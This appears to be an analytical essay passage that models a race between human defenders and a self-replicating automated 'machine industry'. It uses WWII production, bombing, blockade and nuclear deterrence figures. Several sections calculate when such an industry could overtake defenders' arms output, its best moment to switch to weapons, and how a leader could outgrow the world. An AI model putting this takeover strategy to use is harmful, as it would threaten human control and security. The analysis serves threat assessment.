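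According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Corps Expands*, American factories had made only 1,800 military planes that year. In May 1940, as Germany overran western Europe, Roosevelt called for 50,000 a year. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor 19 months later, nearly four years after the January 1938 message.

Orders from Britain and France, which were already in danger, were by far the most important stimulus to the aircraft industry's first expansion, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Until 1940 the Air Corps had no money for the small trial orders that would have taught other manufacturers to make its equipment.

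The American government had studied industrial mobilization since the early 1920s, and its 1939 plan called for a single administrator with wide powers. Gropman explains that Roosevelt shelved it because labour leaders, farm groups and many of his own supporters opposed it, and critics called it a scheme to push the country into war. Roosevelt instead set up a series of advisory bodies, none with clear authority over production. As late as August 1941, the bill to extend the military draft passed by only one vote.

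The planners also made large mistakes. The Army and Navy Munitions Board estimated that an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper in the first two years of a war, but the actual requirement was nearly a million tons. The planners' surveys of industry were more useful. Over 90 per cent of the ordnance contracts the government negotiated during the war went to companies they had surveyed.

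Despite the confusion, munitions output more than tripled during 1941, doubling about every seven months. Aircraft output peaked in March 1944, just under four years after Roosevelt's call for 50,000 planes. About the same amount of time passed between his 1938 message and Pearl Harbor. If the United States had started in January 1938 the effort it began in May 1940, it might have been near peak production when Japan attacked, though with older designs. It had enough warning to mobilize, but waited more than two years before attempting production on that scale.

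An industry that doubled every year would have grown about fivefold in those 28 months. It might also give less warning than Germany and Japan did. They had large armies and were invading their neighbours, while an industry that reinvested everything would have no weapons and might look like an ordinary investment boom. Its new mines, power stations and factories would be hard to hide, but governments would have to decide that the industry was dangerous while it was still a small fraction of the size of their own.

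### Stockpiles and the quality of weapons

The model compares the two sides' annual production capacity, but armies fight with all the weapons they have accumulated. According to *The Production Record*, the United States built almost 300,000 military aircraft between July 1940 and August 1945, about three times its 1944 output. If none had been lost, a rival building at the 1944 rate would have needed about three years to match that stockpile.

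Stockpiles therefore favour the defenders. By the time the machine industry can make 40 units of arms a year, the defenders have made 104. If it switched to arms production then, it would match their annual output but never their stockpile. The best strategy for the machine industry is to keep reinvesting until T / ln 2 years before it needs the weapons, about 17 months if T is one year, and then make only arms. It would switch after 7.4 years, when it had 169 units of capital, and match the defenders' stockpile at 8.8 years.

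Weapons from before the race give the defenders little extra time. If weapons last twenty years and the defenders bought 2 units a year, they start with 40 units, which delay the machine industry by only about three more months. Many countries don't have even that much. *European Defence Readiness* (2025) uses production rates and lead times to estimate how many years European industry would need to bring its 2024 inventories back to their 1990 levels, and relates these times to battlefield losses. The faster a war destroys weapons, the less an old stockpile helps and the more the outcome depends on current output, as in the simple model.

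Either side could have better weapons. If the machine industry's were four times as effective as the defenders', it would need only 10 units of capital and would catch up two years sooner. If the defenders' were four times as effective, it would take two years longer to catch up. The defenders would probably have the advantage at first, because they would have tested designs and trained crews. The machine industry would probably gain it later, because it could redesign its products as it grew. Binder also expects an automated state to need few soldiers. The defenders could run short of people to operate the weapons they built, and the model does not include this.

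### Before the machine industry can run itself

The model starts when the machine industry can copy itself without human workers. Before then, its growth depends on human-run factories, so T doesn't apply. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) makes the same distinction in its model of robot and human populations, treating conventional manufacturing and robots that build robots as separate sources of robots. The second source is still hypothetical. Defenders who began to mobilize before the machine industry could copy itself would be further along when the race started.

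Ordinary factories could also help the machine industry catch up sooner. If outsiders sold it 1 unit of new capital a year, as much as it started with, it would catch up after 4.1 years instead of 5.3. These sales matter most in the first year or two and may come from the defenders' own companies.

A shortage of machine tools would have the opposite effect. Binder expects that once AI can do human work, investors will compete for machinery and construction workers, and prices of physical goods will rise at first. Arms plants would need the same machines and builders, so the boom would slow both the defenders' surge and the machine industry's growth. The machine industry would slow more if it had to make up for missing suppliers. In Binder's model of the American economy, electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time. If the seed's first doubling also took four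 years and each later one took a year, it would catch up after 8.3 years.

The defenders might use AI to direct their human workers. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold, as a one-time gain. It attributes a factor of two to more productive workers, three to better-run companies and two to office workers who switch to manual jobs. In the race model, a tenfold rise would give the defenders 3.3 doubling times, far more than any increase in their arms share could.

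But tenfold seems very optimistic for a country that is mobilizing. The estimate assumes average companies can catch up with the best ones. Field's figures also suggest productivity across American manufacturing fell when companies changed products in a hurry. If AI direction only doubled output, the defenders would gain one doubling time. They would gain nothing if the machine industry's owners kept the best AI to themselves.

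### Limits to the machine industry's growth

Exponential growth has to stop eventually, but this favours the defenders only if it stops early enough. If the machine industry instead follows a logistic curve, like the one Harrison fits to wartime arms output, with a ceiling of 100 units, it catches up with the defenders after 6.0 years rather than the 5.3 years under exponential growth. With a ceiling of 50 units it catches up after 7.6 years, and with a ceiling of 40 or less it never does.

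The Earth's resources probably wouldn't set so low a ceiling. An industry of 40 units would be less than half the size of the defenders' own, which the world already supports. Binder estimates that oil and minerals wouldn't run short until the economy was several times its present size. A single country could run into limits sooner, because it might lack land or have to import electricity or particular ores. Reliance on imported equipment is another weakness. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut output to a third. If the machine industry alone suffered such a loss, it would fall behind by 1.6 doublings.

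Permits could slow construction too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that they would not hold back industry everywhere, because any country that waived them and grew as fast as possible would soon have most of the world's industry. The time this would take depends on the doubling time. A seed of 1 unit would grow to equal the defenders' entire capital after 6.6 years if it doubled every year, and after 13 years if it doubled every two. The essay also considers doubling times of a few months plausible. If the machine industry doubled every six months, it would match the defenders' peak arms output after 2.7 years, before they had finished mobilizing.

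## What defenders could do besides producing more

The race model ends when the machine industry can make as many arms as the defenders can. Harrison's *Why the Rich Won* (2004) finds that in the Second World War the Allies made about twice as many rifles as the Axis, 2.6 times as many combat aircraft and 4.3 times as many armoured vehicles. The Allies still took years to win, so defenders who fell behind might have some time left. They could use it to build their own automated industry or to destroy or blockade their rival's, and some could rely on nuclear weapons.

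### Whether production decided the war

In 1946 the economist Raymond Goldsmith, formerly of the War Production Board, estimated the main powers' munitions output at American prices. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) reprints his figures, and *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) compares the sizes of the economies. The table shows the ratio of Allied to Axis figures for both munitions output and economic size.

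| Year | Total output | Munitions made in the year | Munitions made since 1935 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1941 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 1942 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 1943 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 1944 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

These ratios count the United States and the Soviet Union as Allies throughout, although neither was at war with Germany in 1940. The munitions columns leave out France and Italy.

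In 1941 the Allies already made 2.5 times as many munitions as the Axis, yet suffered some of their worst defeats. Germany had rearmed earlier, so the Allied lead in accumulated weapons was much smaller. Ignoring losses, that lead passed two to one only in 1942. According to Harrison, economic strength began to decide the war at about the same time. The Allies then needed about three more years to win. In the First World War, the countries on the Allied side in November 1914 had a combined pre-war output 2.9 times that of their opponents, colonies included, and the war lasted another four years.

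Goldsmith concluded that the Allies won because they could produce vastly more munitions. Gropman agrees, and quotes Stalin's toast at a 1943 dinner in Tehran that without American machines "we would lose this war". A toast to an ally is weak evidence, but the figures support the same conclusion.

Two wars are too few to establish how large a lead is necessary. The Soviet Union won in the east with about twice as many combat aircraft as Germany used there, while the western Allies had three times as many as their opponents. If an attacking machine industry needed twice the defenders' output, it would have to double once more after matching that output, which would take one to two years at the best-supported speeds. It would then need more time to build a larger arsenal.

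### Winning or holding out with less

Germany defeated France in 1940 although the combined economy of Britain and France had been about 18 per cent larger than Germany's in 1939. China's economy was about 1.4 times the size of the Japanese empire's, but it disintegrated after Japan attacked in 1937. Harrison attributes this to poverty. Most Chinese workers were farmers who produced little beyond what they ate, so the government could not move many of them into war work.

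Some countries held out while producing less than their enemies. In the first half of 1941 Britain was the only great power fighting Germany and Italy, and its output that year was about half that of Germany, Austria, Italy and occupied France combined. The Soviet Union survived 1942 with about 70% of Germany's output.

Harrison (2004) argues that economic strength matters only if the stronger side survives the opening campaign. Germany and Japan planned for short wars, hoping to win before their enemies could mobilize. Once the first attack failed, each side usually responded to defeats by restoring its armies' morale and improving its methods, so the difference in resources became harder to overcome.

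Britain and the Soviet Union also held out while expecting or receiving help from the United States, which had the world's largest economy. Countries facing a machine industry larger than their combined industries would have no richer ally to wait for.

### Building automated industry too

The defenders in the model never copy the machine industry, but real defenders probably would. In Binder's example, a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, slightly more than the Allies' largest yearly advantage in munitions. If doubling takes two years, the same lead means only twice the production.

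A head start of L years multiplies the leader's relative size by 2^(L/T), where T is the doubling time. If the two seeds also differ, at A₁ and A₂, then once both industries are growing

size of the first / size of the second = (A₁ / A₂) × 2^(L/T)

If two industries grow at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same, but the gap in machines widens. If industries of 4 and 1 units both double every year, they reach 32 and 8 units after three years, and the gap grows from 3 units to 24.

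A late starter can make up for lost time with a larger seed. With yearly doubling, a seed four times the size cancels a two-year delay. This favours the defenders, because they own most of the world's existing factories. If the machine industry started with 1 unit, or $54 billion of capital in the American example, defenders starting two years later would need about $216 billion of automated plant to match it. They would also need AI and robots that worked as well as the leader's.

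If the leader grows faster than the follower, the ratio between them widens. A leader that doubles every ten months while the follower doubles every twelve turns a fourfold lead into an eightfold one in five years. If those doubling times are reversed, the follower closes the fourfold gap in ten years.

Binder doubts that governments could agree to do without automated industry. Even if the United States and China both refused it, they would still have to stop every other country from building it.

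### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought considers whether a leading country could come to produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output without attacking anyone. Its argument depends on growth speeding up as an economy gets larger. In its illustration, output follows

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. With k = 0.1, economies of 2 units and 1 unit start out growing at 20 and 10 per cent a year. After four years they have 10 units and 1.7, and the ratio has risen from two to six. The larger economy would become infinite after five years, so the formula has to fail before then.

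The essay raises several objections to its own argument. Countries that trade grow as one economy, so the other three-quarters of the world could outgrow the United States by trading among themselves. A country or bloc would therefore need to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI, and notes that the United States and its allies together already have it. No country makes everything it needs, but a leading country might accept a few bad months or years, or reduce its imports gradually.

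A stronger objection is that followers can copy the technology by taking apart a robot, hiring away staff or stealing designs, or they can buy it. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn most by selling their services abroad. An AI system might direct German workers in German factories to build robots, which would then be in Germany. Forethought concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world only if it made a concerted effort to prevent this spread.

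One reader of Forethought's essay replied that leaks would become rare once AI systems, rather than people, held the sensitive knowledge. The reader also thought that even a small country with a head start of years could outgrow everyone else, unless the others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Leaks could indeed be rare for designs kept inside a data centre, but the argument is less convincing for machines sold around the world. Followers would also have time to catch up if AI stopped improving while industry still had years of growth ahead.

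Another objection is that a bloc with 51 per cent of the world's output might hesitate to exclude the rest, because members with 26 per cent could later exclude those with the other 25. Forethought answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

A company would find it much harder. In Forethought's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on advanced AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months to overtake the $400 trillion that everyone else owns. It would reach $512 trillion if its capital doubled every month, but only $1.7 trillion if its capital doubled every year.

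The leader might also make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources nobody owns yet. Forethought's main example is solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches the Earth. It is unclear why a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 60 per cent of that energy, particularly if other countries understood the stakes.

### Whether authoritarian states would build faster

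Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian governments that lose the race to advanced AI could still win the race to build industry. Such governments can override planning objections and hold down consumption, which raises the share of output they reinvest. The Soviet Union did this before the war. Harrison reports that its fixed capital in machine-building and metallurgy grew more than eightfold between 1928 and 1940, while capital for consumer goods, agriculture and housing stagnated. That is a doubling time of four years or less, compared with 6.6 years for American machine tools during the war. However, the Soviet Union started from a low base, and its population suffered terribly.

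The wartime record is less favourable to dictatorships. Harrison (1998) gives the largest rise in each country's military share of national income over any two years:

| Country | Years | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1940–42 | 44 |
| Japan | 1942–44 | 43 |
| Britain | 1939–41 | 38 |
| United States | 1941–43 | 31–32 |
| Germany | 1939–41 | 29 |
| Italy | 1939–41 | 15 |

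Germany already had a high share in 1939, which left less room for a rise. But Italy managed the smallest shift, and Japan's came too late. Harrison thinks detailed central control mattered less than keeping food, fuel and materials moving between farms, factories and cities under extreme stress. Rich countries were generally better at this, though the Soviet Union was the exception.

A reader of Davidson and MacAskill's discussion raised a different problem for central planning. AI might replace markets for calculation, but prices also reveal what people want and what they would accept in return, which is harder for a planner to work out. This would matter a great deal in an economy that served consumers, but less in one that turned nearly all its output into more machines, so an authoritarian state may well have an advantage in the early doublings if it can get the AI.

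Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that an economy twice the size of its rival's could have a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. The figure probably comes from how long countries have recently taken to double their output, about 30 years. But the lead doesn't follow if the larger economy has only made more copies of the same machines. In 1944 American output was more than four times British output, but American technology was not 60 years ahead. By Harrison's account, Germany made most kinds of weapons better than the United States did.

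### What bombing did to German production

The Allies also tried to destroy their enemies' industry. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), an official inquiry that inspected several hundred German plants and cities, found that total German output held up well until November 1944, more than four years into the bombing campaign.

Raids on cities before the autumn of 1944 set production back for a few weeks at a time. In August 1943 bombers hit the plants around Schweinfurt that made about half of Germany's ball bearings, and September output there fell to 35 per cent of its earlier level. The survey found no measurable effect on essential war production. German companies used their stocks, redesigned equipment and dispersed the work. The raids also damaged machine tools much less than the buildings around them.

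Aircraft output rose after the raids on aircraft plants, but it might have risen further without them. The survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* estimates that between July 1943 and December 1944 Germany made 53,000 aircraft and lost the production of about 18,000 more. On those figures, the attacks kept output about a quarter below what the industry could have built.

The survey attributes much of this resilience to slack, since many German plants ran only one shift. It assumes that Germany had planned for a short war and mobilized late. Harrison (2000) rejects that explanation but agrees that there was slack, because workers and plant were poorly used. A machine industry running day and night would have less slack, but it would already have the machines and robots to make replacements.

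The collapse came when the attacks became much heavier and hit the oil plants and railways that every industry depended on. Allied bombers dropped 481,400 tons on Germany in the second half of 1944, over three times the total for 1943. Output from the synthetic oil plants fell from 316,000 tons a month before the attacks to 17,000 in September. Weekly railway loadings fell from about 900,000 wagons in August to 214,000 at the beginning of March 1945. The survey considered the attack on transport decisive for the economy.

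However, one of its directors, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, wrote in Outlook India that the bombing of German industry, transport and cities was "gravely disappointing". His case is strongest for the factories and cities. It is harder to reconcile with the figures for oil and railways, although the Allied armies were advancing into Germany at the same time and would probably have won anyway.

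Bombing was also no substitute for production. Britain put 40 to 50 per cent of its war output into its air forces and the United States 35 per cent. The two countries lost more than 40,000 aircraft in Europe, many of them beyond repair, and nearly 160,000 airmen.

### The blockade of Japan

Japan depended on ships for oil and raw materials. According to the Strategic Bombing Survey, it entered the war with about 6 million tons of merchant shipping and built, captured or requisitioned another 4.1 million. By the end of the war, 8.9 million tons had been sunk or put out of action, more than half of it by submarines. Like a self-building factory that loses capital faster than it adds it, the fleet shrank. Losses exceeded additions only slightly until the end of 1942, but then sinkings rose far faster than Japanese yards could build. Convoys gave some protection, but together with longer routes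 they cut the freight each ship carried by 43 per cent in the closing months.

Japan's munitions production took a long time to fall. In Goldsmith's figures it doubled between 1942 and 1944, and monthly aircraft output peaked only in September 1944. Japan did this by raising the military share of national income to 76 per cent, which it could not sustain. Total output fell by 4 per cent between 1942 and 1944, then by almost a quarter in 1945. The survey judged that the strangulation of the economy was well under way by March 1945, before the heavy bombing of Japanese cities.

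### Why early losses cost a growing industry more

German factories could repair a bombed workshop and return to their previous output. An industry that grows exponentially also loses everything the destroyed machines would have built. If it loses a fraction f of its capital and then grows as before, the delay is

delay = T × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

Losing half its machines sets an industry back by one doubling time, whatever its size. Losing a fixed number of machines sets a small industry back much longer than a large one, as the table shows for an industry that doubles every year.

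| Size when the loss occurs | Delay from losing half | Delay from losing 0.5 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 12 months | 12 months |
| 4 units | 12 months | 2.3 months |
| 16 units | 12 months | 17 days |
| 64 units | 12 months | 4 days |

The half unit lost at the start would have grown to 16 units after five years. An attacker who waited until then, when the industry had 32 units, would have to destroy 16 to cause the same delay.

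If an industry can't grow without imported chips, a one-year blockade delays it by one year. An industry that doubles every six months would miss two doublings, which would set it back as much as losing three-quarters of its capital. Destroying half its capital would delay it by only six months. The faster an industry grows, the more a blockade of essential imports harms it relative to a single attack, as long as it can't learn to make the parts itself.

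The Allies could not have used this arithmetic against Germany. The British air force dropped 16,000 tons of bombs in 1940 and 676,000 in 1944, because it first had to build the bombers. States today already have the means to do damage early, but an industry that was still small and made no weapons would give them little justification for starting a war. Export controls would be easier to justify at that stage.

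### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons could keep a lead in conventional production from deciding a war, because a country can do enormous damage with very few of them. The United States had made only four by the end of the Second World War. The best evidence is the Cold War. Soviet income per head was about a third of the American level in 1950, 1973 and 1987, by the estimates in Harrison (1998), yet the United States never found a safe way to disarm or defeat the Soviet Union. A state that could retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack could deter an invasion without matching a machine industry's tanks or drones.

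Shulman replies that enough industrial growth could make a defence against nuclear missiles possible. If each interceptor independently has an even chance of stopping a warhead, then with ten interceptors per warhead, about one warhead in a thousand gets through. Defending against 1,000 warheads would take 10,000 interceptors, which a sufficiently large industry could make, and about one warhead would still get through.

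The weak point is the assumption that interceptors fail independently. If there were a one-in-ten chance that a single flaw disabled the whole defence, making more interceptors of the same kind would not reduce that chance. Even a strong defence can let many attackers through. The Strategic Bombing Survey counted 2,550 Japanese suicide missions between October 1944 and the end of the Okinawa campaign, and 475 of them, or 18.6 per cent, scored hits or damaging near misses despite American superiority in the air. The American fleet survived these losses, but no country could accept the same rate of hits from nuclear warheads.

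A few doublings of present-day industry would therefore probably not overcome a large nuclear force, but many doublings might, along with better ways of finding hidden missiles. A country with such a force could not be sure in advance when it would stop being a deterrent. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and would depend on an ally's promise to use its own.

Deterrence could also protect the machine industry. The Allies bombed Germany and blockaded Japan without risking nuclear retaliation, but an industry in a nuclear-armed state would be far more dangerous to attack. If the industry's owner outgrew everyone else peacefully, as in Forethought's scenario, the defenders' own nuclear weapons might never have an invasion to deter. The defenders would have to threaten nuclear war over the building of factories, and the owner would have good reason to doubt the threat.
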